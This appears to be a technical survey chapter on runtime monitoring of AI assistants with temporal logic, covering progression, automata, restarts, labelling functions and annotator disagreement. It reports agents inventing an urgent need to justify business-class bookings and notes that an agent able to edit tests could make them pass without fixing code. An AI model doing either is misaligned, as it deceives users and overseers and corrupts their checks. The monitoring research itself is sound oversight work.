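The witness is short because it omits every step that changed nothing. For Rule B in the example, it contains step 1, where the request came in, and step 3, where the handover answered it. When the assistant ships before payment, the witness for Rule A contains only the shipment at step 4. This is enough to locate the breach, but the violation also depends on there being no payment in steps 1 to 3, which the witness doesn't show. A reviewer who suspects that the labelling function missed a payment has to check the full log.

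TRAC's soundness theorem assumes a perfect labelling function, one that never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. Then, if TRAC reports a violation, no continuation of the conversation can satisfy the formula, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. The proof applies the progression theorem at each step to show that a continuation satisfies the original formula exactly when it satisfies the residual formula, and no continuation can satisfy "false". No labelling function that reads free text is perfect, so in practice the theorem guarantees only that the verdict follows from the labels, and a single wrong label can make a final verdict wrong.

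### Verdicts that progression misses

The theorem also leaves out the verdict "not yet decided". TRAC sometimes gives this verdict when the three-valued semantics would give a conclusive one, and logicians therefore call progression incomplete. The rules about receipts are an example. When the customer opts out before getting a receipt, the residual formula is

F receipt ∧ G ¬receipt ∧ G(opt_out → G ¬receipt).

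Nothing can satisfy this formula, since its first two parts contradict each other. TRAC still reports "not yet decided", because the formula is not literally "false" and the progression rules do not check for contradictions between its parts. TRAC reports the violation only when the assistant later sends a receipt, if it ever does.

In other cases the verdict merely comes late. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, discuss the formula F(p ∧ (X q ∨ X ¬q)), which is equivalent to F p. If p holds at the first step, every continuation satisfies the formula. But progression leaves q ∨ ¬q in the residual formula, and unless the program simplifies this to "true", the verdict arrives one step late.

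Bauer and Falcone overlooked such cases in their 2011 theorem, which equated every residual formula other than "true" and "false" with an undecided verdict. They acknowledged the cases in the 2016 journal version of *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* but argued, in a passage that Alamdari and colleagues quote, that they "seldom occur in real specifications". This is plausible for a single rule taken from a catalogue of patterns, but less so for a company whose marketing, legal and sales departments each add their own rules. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), a paper on business processes, treats rules that contradict each other only in certain circumstances as a separate class worth monitoring.

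The remedy is to check after each step whether anything can still satisfy the residual formula. Winkler and colleagues do this, and prove that their monitor always reports the correct one of the four verdicts. The check is slow in the worst case. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) explains that a step-by-step evaluation that ignores tautologies and contradictions takes polynomial time, whereas computing the exact three-valued verdict is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general algorithm for it is known. In Winkler and colleagues' tests on propositional formulas, these checks took 62% of the running time on average.

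### Compiling the formula into an automaton

The more common approach is to do the difficult reasoning in advance and turn the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one state to another as it processes each step. For Rule A, three states are enough:

| State | Verdict | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | not yet decided | *paid* if the step contains pay; *breached* if it contains ship but not pay; otherwise *waiting* |
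| paid | satisfied | always *paid* |
| breached | violated | always *breached* |

Bauer and colleagues build a machine of the same shape for a C++ programming error in which a program starts a new thread before it has finished initialising.

Their general construction begins with two Büchi automata, one for the formula and one for its negation. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading the trace. The construction marks the states from which each automaton can still accept some infinite trace. If the automaton for the formula can't be in a marked state after a finite trace, no continuation satisfies the formula, and the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for the negation can't be in one, no continuation violates the formula, and the verdict is "satisfied". Finally, the construction makes both automata deterministic,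 combines them and merges redundant states, which gives the smallest possible deterministic monitor. Unlike plain progression, this monitor is complete, so it would report the conflict over the receipt at the opt-out.

The drawback is that the monitor can be very large. Translating a formula into Büchi automata can increase its size exponentially, and making the automata deterministic can increase it exponentially again, so a formula of length n can produce a monitor with roughly 2^(2^n) states. For some formulas, no smaller deterministic monitor exists.

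For Rule B under LTLf, the automaton has two states, one with a request outstanding and one without, which correspond to the two residual formulas in the worked example. Winkler and colleagues note that, with suitable simplification, each residual formula corresponds to a state in the construction of the automaton. Progression therefore builds only the part of the automaton that the conversation reaches.

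If a customer asks for a human ten times before the handover, a program that doesn't simplify the formula will store F handover ten times. In the worst case, the formula doubles in length at every step. With simplification, only finitely many residual formulas are possible, so they eventually repeat and the program can reuse earlier results.

### Cost, explanation and new rules

Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on two collections of formulas. The first came from a competition for programs that generate systems from specifications. The second, which is closer to company policy, consisted of large conjunctions of rules extracted from the event logs of real business processes. They paired these conjunctions with recorded traces and allowed 180 seconds for each of the 3,637 pairs.

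| Method | Pairs finished | Median time when finished |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton, built with the Lydia library | 2,621 | 0.09 s |
| Automaton, built with the Spot library | 2,621 | 0.01 s |
| Progression with satisfiability checks | 3,535 | 0.19 s |
| Progression until the Spot automaton is ready | 3,577 | 0.11 s |

Automata are faster when the program can build them, but almost all the timeouts happened during construction. Whenever progression timed out on a pair that the automaton could handle, the final verdict was permanent, probably because proving that no continuation works is harder than finding one that does. The last method in the table starts with progression and switches to the automaton once a parallel process has built it.

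For a handful of short rules like A and B, the difference hardly matters, because both methods process a whole trace in a fraction of a second and a labelling function that calls a language model at every step will probably take longer. It becomes important for a policy manual with dozens of rules joined into one formula. Monitoring each rule separately avoids the large formula but misses conflicts between rules, such as the one over the receipt.

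Progression has a bigger advantage when formulas compare numbers, for instance to require that a discount never shrinks from one offer to the next. No algorithm can solve the monitoring problem for all such formulas, but progression succeeded on 32 of 36 examples from the literature, including all 19 on which the automaton method succeeded.

Brunello and colleagues evaluate the formula directly on the trace so far, without automata or residual formulas. This takes time proportional to the length of the trace multiplied by the length of the formula. It gives the exact verdict only if every trace that settles the formula also contains all the information needed to evaluate it, a condition that F(p ∧ (X q ∨ X ¬q)) fails. They prove that on finite traces the condition always holds for formulas consisting of G or F followed by a formula about the past. Rule A in its past form, G(ship → O pay),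 is one of these. Any safety property expressible in LTLf has an equivalent of this form with G, so in principle a designer can write every such rule in a form that this method can monitor exactly. Rule B is not a safety property under LTLf either, since a late handover can still repair a violation, and the method doesn't apply.

Progression's output is easier to interpret than an automaton's. A reviewer can see from "F handover ∧ B" that a handover is due, whereas an automaton built from forty rules would show only a state number, such as 212. Winkler and colleagues add that progression can give a separate verdict for each rule in a conjunction, which is hard to do with a single large automaton. Alamdari and colleagues also use the readable formula when they prompt an agent to avoid a predicted violation.

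Another advantage, according to Alamdari and colleagues, is that a company can add or remove rules during operation without recompiling anything, as long as the labelling function already supplies the propositions those rules use. This is an advantage over a single automaton for the whole policy, but not over a small automaton for each rule, because a company can add another small automaton just as easily.

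### Restarting after a verdict

Since conclusive verdicts are final, basic TRAC can find only one violation of a rule per conversation. An agent that ships ten unpaid orders gets the same verdict as an agent that ships one, and a single early labelling error can leave a long session with the wrong verdict. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define a variant, TRAC with Reset, and use it in their detection experiments. After every verdict of satisfied or violated, the variant restores the original formula, empties the witness, and continues monitoring at the next step. They adopted the idea from research on business processes.

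Restarting after a violation makes it possible to count violations, but restarting after satisfaction has an unwelcome effect on rules like Rule A, as the last two steps of the example show.

| Step | Labels | Formula before the step | Formula after it | Verdict | Formula after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {pay} | A | true | satisfied | A |
| 5 | {ship} | A | false | violated | A |

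Under a rule that forbids shipping before payment, the payment satisfies the rule, but the restart erases the record of it, and the monitor then flags a legitimate shipment. The labels are correct, so a better labelling function would not help. Every "no X before Y" rule is at risk. In Alamdari and colleagues' logistics test, for instance, package 2 had to be delivered before package 1. Such a rule is safe only if the proposition for package 2's delivery stays true afterwards, instead of being true only at the step when the delivery happens.

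Rule A can be repaired in the same way. Let ordinary code maintain a proposition *paid*, which becomes true at the first payment and stays true. This is the one-bit memory for O pay from the past-time version of the rule. The specification then becomes

G(ship → paid).

Step 4 now has the labels {pay, paid} and step 5 has {ship, paid}, and the formula progresses to itself at both steps. Because the formula begins with G, it never becomes "true", so the monitor restarts only after a violation. Each unpaid shipment triggers its own violation, and paid shipments trigger none. The designer could instead change the algorithm to restart only after violations, but with the original Rule A the monitor would then stop checking at the first payment.

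In the repaired version, one payment covers every later shipment. If customers place several orders in one chat, the shop may want a new payment before each shipment:

((¬ship) W pay) ∧ G(ship → X((¬ship) W pay))

After each shipment, this formula forbids another until a payment follows. It never progresses to "true" either, so it works with restarts.

Restarting can also hide violations. Suppose customers ask for a human at steps 1 and 3 and never get one. Under the version of Rule B that allows three further steps for a handover, the deadlines pass at steps 4 and 6. The monitor reports a violation at step 4 and restarts. The restart also deletes the request from step 3, so the monitor never reports the second violation. To count violations correctly, the program would have to drop only the failed part of the residual formula and keep the rest. Progression makes this possible because each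 pending request is a separate part of the formula.

A company may care more about what happens after a violation than about the number of violations. For this purpose, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints* introduces rules that refer to the verdicts on other rules, such as a rule that a breach of Rule A must trigger an alert to staff. It uses LDLf, an extension of LTLf with the expressive power of regular expressions, in which a designer can write a formula that is true exactly when another formula has a given verdict. The alert rule is then an ordinary specification that the same kind of automaton can monitor.

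## Labelling functions: from text to propositions

Progression and automata both work on sets of labels, and neither can correct a wrong label. These sets come from the labelling function L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P, which takes the history up to each step and returns the propositions true at that step.

Because L is a function, the same history must give the same set. The definition also prevents later events from changing a label. If the assistant transfers a customer at step 3 and the customer reports at step 6 that nobody picked up, the label from step 3 stays the same, and the designer needs another proposition, such as *handover_failed*, to record what the customer reported. An auditor with the finished log could relabel step 3, but the audit's verdict might then differ from the live monitor's.

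### How much of the history to read

In the simplest case, L depends only on the last input-output pair. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an input that describes a red traffic light and an output whose action is to stop. L labels this pair *red_light* and *stop*.

In the shop dialogue, *handover* at step 3 can be harder to label. If the customer has just typed "Thanks, I'll wait" and the reply is "She's with you now", the exchange alone doesn't show who "she" is. The labeller has to read back at least to step 1, where the assistant's offer to find a colleague makes this clear. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, each position in a trace carries the whole history up to that event, because a proposition may depend on several events.

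A labeller that reads the whole dialogue so far at every step reads n(n+1)/2 steps in total for a dialogue of n steps. For a dialogue of 40 steps, that is 820, compared with 40 if it reads only the current step each time. A fixed window of, say, five steps reduces the computation but fails when the offer is older than that. Alternatively, ordinary code can keep a short list of facts, such as "transfer to a colleague pending", and pass it to the labeller with the last exchange.

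A labeller that reads the whole history could also do the monitor's work. With a proposition *shipped_unpaid*, Rule A would reduce to G ¬shipped_unpaid, and the check on the order of events would move from the formula to the labeller, where it may be much harder to inspect. For this reason, Li and colleagues exclude propositions that already contain the verdict.

### Kinds of labeller

Alamdari and colleagues count any mechanism that maps a stretch of dialogue to labels as a labelling function. The main kinds compare as follows.

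| Labeller | Input | Output | Cost | Same answer on a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser of tool calls | tool name, arguments, result | true or false | negligible | yes |
| Text patterns | the words of a message | true if a pattern matches | negligible to run, but somebody must maintain the patterns | yes |
| Trained classifier | a message, sometimes with earlier ones | a score or a label from a fixed list | training examples, then little per step | normally, until retraining |
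| Prompted language model | text and descriptions of the propositions | any label the designer describes | a model call at each step | not guaranteed |
| Unit test | a program or file the agent produced | pass or fail | the time to run the test | yes, if the environment is the same |
| Human reviewer | anything a person can read | a judgement | staff time | not guaranteed |

Parsers are the most dependable labelling functions where they apply, because a tool call already has a fixed format. In the agent monitor of Anand and colleagues, a proposition consists of a tool name and a condition on the call's arguments and, if needed, its result. For example, *booked_flight* is true when the agent calls the booking tool for the right route, while *booked_flight_ok* also requires a result that confirms the booking. The monitor can evaluate *booked_flight* before the call runs, in time to block it,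 but can evaluate *booked_flight_ok* only after the call returns its result. In the shop example, *ship* should become true as soon as the assistant proposes the call, and *pay* only once the payment system confirms the charge.

A parser can also read the state of the world. *LogicGuard* (2025), which supervises agents in a simulated home, uses simple rules to generate propositions from the robot's hands and the objects around it. For instance, whenever a hand holds an object, a rule adds the proposition that the object is in hand.

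Parsers fail when they read the wrong fields. Anand and colleagues found such a fault in the scorer of SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures. In the benchmark's patient-intake tasks, the agent looks up facts such as insurance status and passes them to a registration tool. The scorer reads the tool's output but not its arguments, and the simulated tool returns the correct output whatever the arguments are. Among runs scored as successes, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration call that did not match the lookups.

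The source of a field also matters. In the travel tests, agents often invented an urgent business need to book business class. A labeller that took urgency from the agent's booking call would have treated the invented need as real. Anand and colleagues instead take urgency from the user's original request, which the agent cannot change.

Text patterns take little compute but break easily. The pattern "connect you to a colleague" wrongly detects a handover in "I can't connect you to a colleague" and misses the one in "Maria will take it from here". *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* calls text matching fragile because language models vary their wording, and monitors tool calls instead. Enough patterns can still support a serious monitor, and Li and colleagues use 52 fixed matchers.

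Trained labellers, such as the intent classifiers in older chatbots, are fast and consistent, but adding a proposition usually requires new training examples, and accuracy can drop on messages unlike those in training.

A prompted language model needs only a description of each proposition. In their published prompt, Alamdari and colleagues give the model a text and a list of propositions, and ask it to check whether the action uses the named item or performs the named action. Anand and colleagues restrict the answers further. For each tool that returns free text, their specification lists a few permitted labels, and the model must choose one or none. The model also turns the user's request into a structured event, such as a request to travel from Toronto to Chicago with *urgent* set to false. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, this cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per test case.

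A language model may answer the same question differently on a second run, so it is not strictly a function. Anand and colleagues store each label of a tool's output with its step, so later checks read the stored value instead of querying the model again.

Unit tests work well as labelling functions for agents that write software. If the rule is that no code may be merged before the tests pass, the test suite determines whether *tests_pass* is true. But the suite covers only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent with permission to edit the tests can make the proposition true without fixing the program.

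A human reviewer can handle text that no other labeller can, but a live monitor has to hold back the reply while somebody reads it. Human reviewers are therefore better suited to audits and to the few cases where automated labels are uncertain. They also disagree about what some propositions mean.

A designer can mix these kinds. The shop can take *pay* and *ship* from its payment and order systems, and *handover* from the chat platform's logs if they record transfers. The labelling function then doesn't have to work out who "she" is, and only *ask_human* needs a language model.

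### Scores and thresholds

Many classifiers return a number, whereas LTL propositions must be true or false. The score is usually converted with a threshold θ, so that the proposition is true if the score is at least θ. Suppose a classifier gives the message "Is there anybody I could talk to about this?" a score of 0.6 for *ask_human*. Rule B then requires a handover if θ is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7.

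Whether a low threshold is cautious depends on the proposition's role in the formula. A low threshold for *ask_human* creates more duties, so the monitor misses fewer ignored requests. A low threshold for *handover* makes it miss more, because a doubtful handover can cancel a real duty. In Rule A, a cautious designer would set a low threshold for *ship* and a high one for *pay*.

A single score also conceals the difference between missing and conflicting evidence. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace it with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. From r observations in favour of a proposition and s against it, they compute

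b = r/(r+s+W), d = s/(r+s+W), u = W/(r+s+W)

where W is a constant, often 2, that controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks. The expected probability that the proposition is true is b + a·u, where a is the probability assumed before any evidence. With a = 0.5 and W = 2, two very different situations get the same probability:

| Evidence | b | d | u | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
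| nine for, nine against | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A threshold on the probability treats both rows alike. Herd and colleagues suggest other decision rules, such as requiring belief to exceed disbelief by a set margin and uncertainty to stay below a limit. Under that rule, neither row counts as true or as false. More text might resolve the first case, but the second probably needs a person to judge it or a clearer definition. If the observations are repeated answers from one language model, they are not independent, and adding them up makes the uncertainty u too small.

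Subjective LTL, the logic that Herd and colleagues propose, carries the three numbers through the formula and applies a decision rule to the combined result. It has no "until", so it cannot express Rule A in its original form, but it can express the version with a stored payment, G(ship → paid). Herd and colleagues illustrate the logic only on a simple example. A designer who stays with ordinary LTL can apply the same decision rules to individual labels and send any undecided labels to a reviewer.

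### What counts as a step

The choice of step can change the verdict even when every label is correct. Suppose the assistant orders the shipment, then charges the card, then writes, "Your payment went through. Your parcel is on its way," all within one turn.

| One step is | Trace | Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| a turn | {pay, ship} | satisfied |
| a sentence of the reply | {pay}, {ship} | satisfied |
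| a tool call | {ship}, {pay} | violated |

Only the trace of tool calls preserves the real order of events, because the sentences follow the order in which the assistant reported them. A monitor that has to use turns could at least mark uncertain verdicts as such. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*, study recorders that keep observed values but not the exact times at which they occurred. Some formulas then have no certain answer, so they define a three-valued logic for formulas about the past. For {pay, ship}, that approach would allow the verdict "unknown" where ordinary LTL reports that Rule A is satisfied.

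A trace made only of tool calls has the opposite weakness. It omits everything the assistant says, so a promise of a refund made without a tool call does not appear in it. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor cannot check an agent's written answers. Labelling each sentence captures promises and admissions, but it takes more labelling calls than labelling each turn, and a sentence often makes no sense without the one before it.

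The meaning of "next" also depends on what counts as a step. In *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems*, the user chooses a sampling event, and each occurrence advances time by one step. The demonstration uses the start of a tool call. One of its rules requires that after a transfer to the greeting agent, the next event is a call to the greeting tool and the one after that is a transfer back. In the published transcript, the agents write a sentence to the user between these calls, but the rule still holds because only tool calls count as steps. If messages also counted, the same correct behaviour would violate the rule.

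Each tool call in the demonstration is a separate step, so only one of the demonstration's propositions can be true at a time. Rules about events that happen together therefore need steps that cover several tool calls, or a proposition that records the earlier event.

### How accurate are language models as labellers?

Alamdari and colleagues measured six models in three simulated environments. In IPC-Trucks an agent delivers packages by truck, in TextWorld it cooks a meal, and in ScienceWorld it carries out a task with a thermometer. The correct labels came from code that reads the simulation's state directly.

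| Model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.01. In TextWorld, the smallest model is clearly worse than the others. In IPC-Trucks, all six models score between 0.77 and 0.79, so using a much larger model barely helps.

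Alamdari and colleagues give no reason for this plateau. One possibility is that some of the trucks' rules concern facts that a single action doesn't reveal. For example, whether an area of the truck is free depends on all the loading and unloading so far. In the published prompt, the labeller is asked only which items an action uses and what the action does. If that is the cause, the labeller needs more history rather than a stronger model, but the experiment does not test this.

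Even the high scores need some caution, because the steps in these environments are short actions, such as taking a knife, and the propositions are often worded much like the actions. Accuracy can also overstate how good a labeller is when most propositions are false most of the time. With 40 propositions of which exactly one is true at each step, a labeller that always returned the empty set would get 97.5% of the individual labels right. The published figures do not separate false positives from false negatives.

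Anand and colleagues measured labellers indirectly in 2026. They varied the labeller while keeping the agent and the rules the same, and recorded the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all three of its runs. The table shows results for two agents in each of two task domains, retail and Sneaky Sasquatch.

| Labeller | Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 agent | Sneaky Sasquatch, Gemma 4 agent | Retail, Qwen3 agent | Retail, Gemma 4 agent |
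|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 79 | 35 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 | 62 | 39 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68 | 60 | 44 | 28 |
| five other open-weight models | 2–7 | 5–9 | 35–44 | 25–28 |

In Sneaky Sasquatch, when the five open-weight models without special training did the labelling, agents performed worse with the monitor than without it. Without the monitor, the same agents succeeded on 33% and 23% of the tasks, even when success required all five runs to succeed. In the retail domain, the choice of labeller made little difference. As in the results of Alamdari and colleagues, the value of a better model depends heavily on the domain.

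A small model can learn to label text. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on labels from GPT-4.1 and tested it on groups of domains that they had left out of its training. With four different agents, it did better than GPT-4.1 in some domains and worse in others. In Sneaky Sasquatch, for example, the Gemma 4 agent succeeded in all five runs on 58% of tasks with Qwen3-4B as the labeller and on 79% with GPT-4.1.

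Anand and colleagues' preparation of training data also gives a rough measure of how stable labels are under paraphrasing. They used OpenAI's Codex to paraphrase 160 texts three times each, then had GPT-4.1 label the results. The labels matched the originals for 441 of the 480 paraphrases (92%). Some of the other 39 labels may have changed because the paraphrase altered the meaning. Neither group tested labels on conversations with customers, who may hint, joke or change their minds mid-sentence.

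## Why labels are hard to define in ambiguous contexts

The label *ask_human* is hard to apply to ambiguous messages when the shop has never decided which messages count as asking for a human. If a customer writes, "Please connect me to a person," and the labelling function leaves out *ask_human*, it has made a mistake, and a better model or more context might prevent similar ones. But when another customer writes, "Does anybody there ever pick up a phone?", one careful reader takes this as a request for a human and another takes it as a complaint about the service. A better model can't determine which label is correct until the shop decides whether such messages count.

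TRAC's soundness theorem and the accuracy figures for labellers both depend on every label having a correct value. The message about the phone has no correct label until someone decides what the proposition means.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Asks for a human" is ambiguous, since it can mean wanting a transfer now or wanting to know whether a transfer is possible. Alamdari and colleagues give an example of a rule that an assistant must greet the customer warmly and state its agent identification number before the conversation continues. "Warmly greets" is vague because people know roughly what warmth is, but no line separates a warm greeting from a merely polite one.

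### Messages that readers label differently

Each of these invented messages could count as asking for a human or not.

| Message | Case for *ask_human* | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm getting nowhere with a machine." | The alternative to a machine is a person. | The customer complains but requests nothing. |
| "My sister says to just keep typing 'agent'." | People seldom mention this trick unless they hope it will work. | The customer is quoting somebody else's advice. |
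| "If the reset fails, I'll want to speak to someone." | The customer has said what they want. | The reset hasn't failed. |
| "Oh, I'm sure a human would be far too much to ask." | As irony, it is a request. | Taken literally, the customer has given up on the idea. |
| "Yes, the second one." | The assistant's second offer was a call from a colleague. | The customer had also just named two products. |

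Quotation causes the same trouble in content policies. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote some. A second check can help with figurative speech. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a fast classifier flags messages that may signal danger, and a slower reasoning model then filters out metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events. This works when the rest of the conversation makes clear what the speaker meant, but the customer with the helpful sister may never say anything more on the subject.

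The conditional request has a further complication. Suppose the reset fails three steps later and the customer writes only "Didn't work." That message doesn't ask for a human, but the earlier one turns it into a request. The designer can leave this inference to the labeller, or define two simpler propositions and let the formula connect them:

G(ask_if_fails → G(reset_failed → F handover))

Warmth also depends on what the customer has said. "Hi there! Great to have you with us today!" is usually a warm greeting, but it is callous if the customer's first message was "My mother has died and I need to close her account". A labeller that reads only the assistant's output will give the greeting the same label in both cases.

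These studies include no agreement figures for warm greetings, but *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports a similar judgement. Annotators rated whether the user's turns in test dialogues sounded natural, and the share rated natural ranged from 11.9% for one annotator to 100% for another.

Refusals can be partial. Suppose a customer asks for a courier's home address, and the assistant replies, "I can't share that, but he starts his round at the Mill Lane depot at seven." The assistant has refused the request but still told the customer where to find the courier. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a human rater and an automated labeller sorted 105 replies by how each handled a request. The labeller agreed with the human on 35 of the 38 replies the human classed as compliance, 18 of the 21 classed as refusals and 14 of the 15 classed as requests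 for clarification, but on only five of the other 31. The disagreements included replies classed as "safe help", which lies between complying and refusing.

### Events without a clear moment

A trace assigns each event to a step, but some events build up gradually. A customer writes "That isn't what I asked" at step 2, "You're not understanding me" at step 3 and "I need someone who does" at step 4. One reader places the request for a human at step 2 and another at step 4. Under the version of Rule B that allows three further steps for a handover, a transfer at step 6 violates the rule on the first reading and satisfies it on the second.

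Areias and colleagues measured disagreement about when risk begins in a conversation. Five psychologists labelled 662 synthetic conversations, built from real accounts of mental health problems, for risk of self-harm or harm to others. In the 426 conversations that more than one psychologist considered risky, they placed the start of the risk at the same turn in 61.3% of cases and more than one turn apart in 25.4%. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, also found lower agreement on multi-turn conversations than on single exchanges. According to the paper, this is probably because annotators can't tell when the risk begins or whether an early turn is still legitimate teaching.

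The uncertainty also affects how testers score automated labellers. The system of Areias and colleagues caught 92% of risky conversations but only 57% of the individual turns that the psychologists had marked. When it found a risk, it seldom flagged it at an earlier turn than the psychologists did and often flagged it later. This is partly because the researchers counted a turn as risky if even one psychologist had marked it, which tends to place the start of a risk earlier.

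### When a later message changes an earlier one

At step 1 a customer writes, "Can you put me back through to Sam?" The labeller assigns *ask_human*, as most people would. At step 4 the customer explains, "Sam, your other chatbot. The one with the green icon." An auditor who has read the whole log will conclude that the customer never asked for a human. If the chat closes without a handover, the live monitor will therefore report a violation of Rule B that the auditor would not.

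Li and colleagues never revise old labels, even in an audit, so live monitoring and auditing cannot produce conflicting labels. However, the audit repeats any misunderstanding that only a later message could have cleared up.

The two ways of labelling answer different questions. Labels that use only the conversation so far show whether the assistant acted properly on what it could have known. Labels with hindsight show whether customers got what they wanted. A company that cares about both could keep two traces, as long as nobody compares a verdict from one with a verdict from the other. It can also let the live trace catch up by adding a proposition for the correction:

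G(ask_human → F(handover ∨ withdrawn))

Here *withdrawn* becomes true at step 4 and ends the duty.

Hindsight can also make a live labeller look worse than it is. Human annotators who read a whole transcript before labelling its beginning may mark risks that were not visible at that point. In a fair test of a live labeller, annotators see the transcript one turn at a time.

### Propositions nobody listed

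Suppose a customer mentions being deaf and asks for a human, and the assistant transfers the chat to a telephone line. The trace contains {ask_human} and then {handover}, which satisfies Rule B. Both labels are correct, but the trace doesn't record that a deaf customer was sent to a telephone line, because nobody had thought of a proposition for it.

Alamdari and colleagues list as a limitation of their framework that it may be hard to determine all the propositions that need labels. A monitor can't detect a missing proposition, because its formula refers only to propositions on the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a practice from qualitative research that might help. Researchers who sort interview passages by theme put those that are hard to classify under a temporary "miscellaneous" heading and return to them later. A shop could add a proposition *other_need* for messages that state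 a need no other proposition covers, and have staff read those messages every month.

### The granularity dilemma

The designer also has to decide how much each proposition should cover. Like *shipped_unpaid*, the proposition *unsafe_reply* already contains the verdict, so the temporal logic adds nothing. The witness then contains only a step number and the word "unsafe".

The other extreme is to label surface cues, such as whether a message contains the word "agent". Such labels fail in the same way as text patterns, since "Someone with a pulse, please" doesn't contain the word. Li and colleagues describe both dangers and look for facts in between. They replace a single proposition for harmful delivery with several: whether the user pursues a harmful objective, whether the user asks how to carry it out, whether the reply has substance, whether it gives procedural detail and whether it effectively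 refuses. (Each candidate also has to pass a set of admission criteria.)

These propositions still require judgement. The reply about the courier shows how hard it can be to say whether a refusal is "effective". Li and colleagues also define "partial assistance" as incomplete help that may support later escalation, so the labeller has to guess what the user might do next. Smaller propositions help people who dispute a verdict find out which fact they disagree about. If they disagree about whether the reply contained procedural detail or general background, they can look at the same sentence together.

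Oesterling and colleagues provide some evidence of how well simple facts about a text can predict a broad judgement about it. They compiled 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and recorded which ones were present in each text, without judging whether the mention was harmful. They then learned a simple set of rules for each annotator, of the form "unsafe if any of these combinations of concepts is present". On texts about drugs and weapons, the rules matched 71% to 91% of the labels, depending on the annotator, but missed 12% to 53% of the texts that the annotator had called unsafe. Some of those misses may have occurred because the automatic method of detecting concepts was crude. Others probably involve considerations that the concepts did not cover.

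### How often annotators disagree

Raw agreement, like accuracy, can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If both call 90% of greetings warm, chance alone produces agreement on 82%. Actual agreement of 85% then gives a κ of only 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha (α) is a related measure that also handles larger groups and missing labels. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

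Several studies from 2026 report agreement between annotators for dialogue. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) tests medical chat agents whose patients interrupt them. In one task, two annotators judged whether the agent had asked a particular question about eye redness. In another, their judgement depended on how strictly they read the criteria for escalating a case. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) codes conversations with AI companions for 49 behaviours and could calculate α for 36 of them. Areias and colleagues asked psychologists whether the assistant had escalated appropriately and preserved its rapport with the user.

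| Judgement | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked about eye redness | *When Patients Cut In* | κ = 1.00 |
| Judgement with an open threshold for escalation | *When Patients Cut In* | κ = 0.83 |
| The conversation contains a risk | Areias and colleagues | α = 0.79 |
| This turn contains a risk | Areias and colleagues | α = 0.60 |
| The assistant escalated appropriately | Areias and colleagues | α = 0.43 |
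| The assistant preserved rapport | Areias and colleagues | α = 0.30 |
| Companion behaviours, median | *From Reliance to Overreliance* | α = 0.76 |
| Compulsive return to the companion | *From Reliance to Overreliance* | α = 0.53 |
| The user's turn sounds natural | *Useless but Safe?* | κ = 0.06 |

The studies differ in their raters and material, so small differences between rows mean little. Across them, though, people agree on whether a specific question was asked and disagree about tone, rapport and appropriateness. "Asks for a human" probably belongs in the upper half of the table and "warmly greets" near the bottom.

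The lowest figure needs careful interpretation because the majority rated 82.1% of the turns as natural, and κ falls when one label is much more common than the others. The choice of measure can make a large difference. Agreement on the psychologists' turn labels is 0.60 with α but 0.88 with Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare labels.

Labels from language models also differ from human labels and from one another. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Nano, given a written rubric, agreed with the human labels in two safety datasets with κ of 0.84 and 0.77. Oesterling and colleagues compared five models on the texts about drugs and weapons and found that any two models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples.

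Broad principles produce more disagreement between labellers. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five open-weight models whether real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One dissenter out of five is a low threshold for disagreement, but a company that used only one of these models as its labeller would not detect any disagreement.

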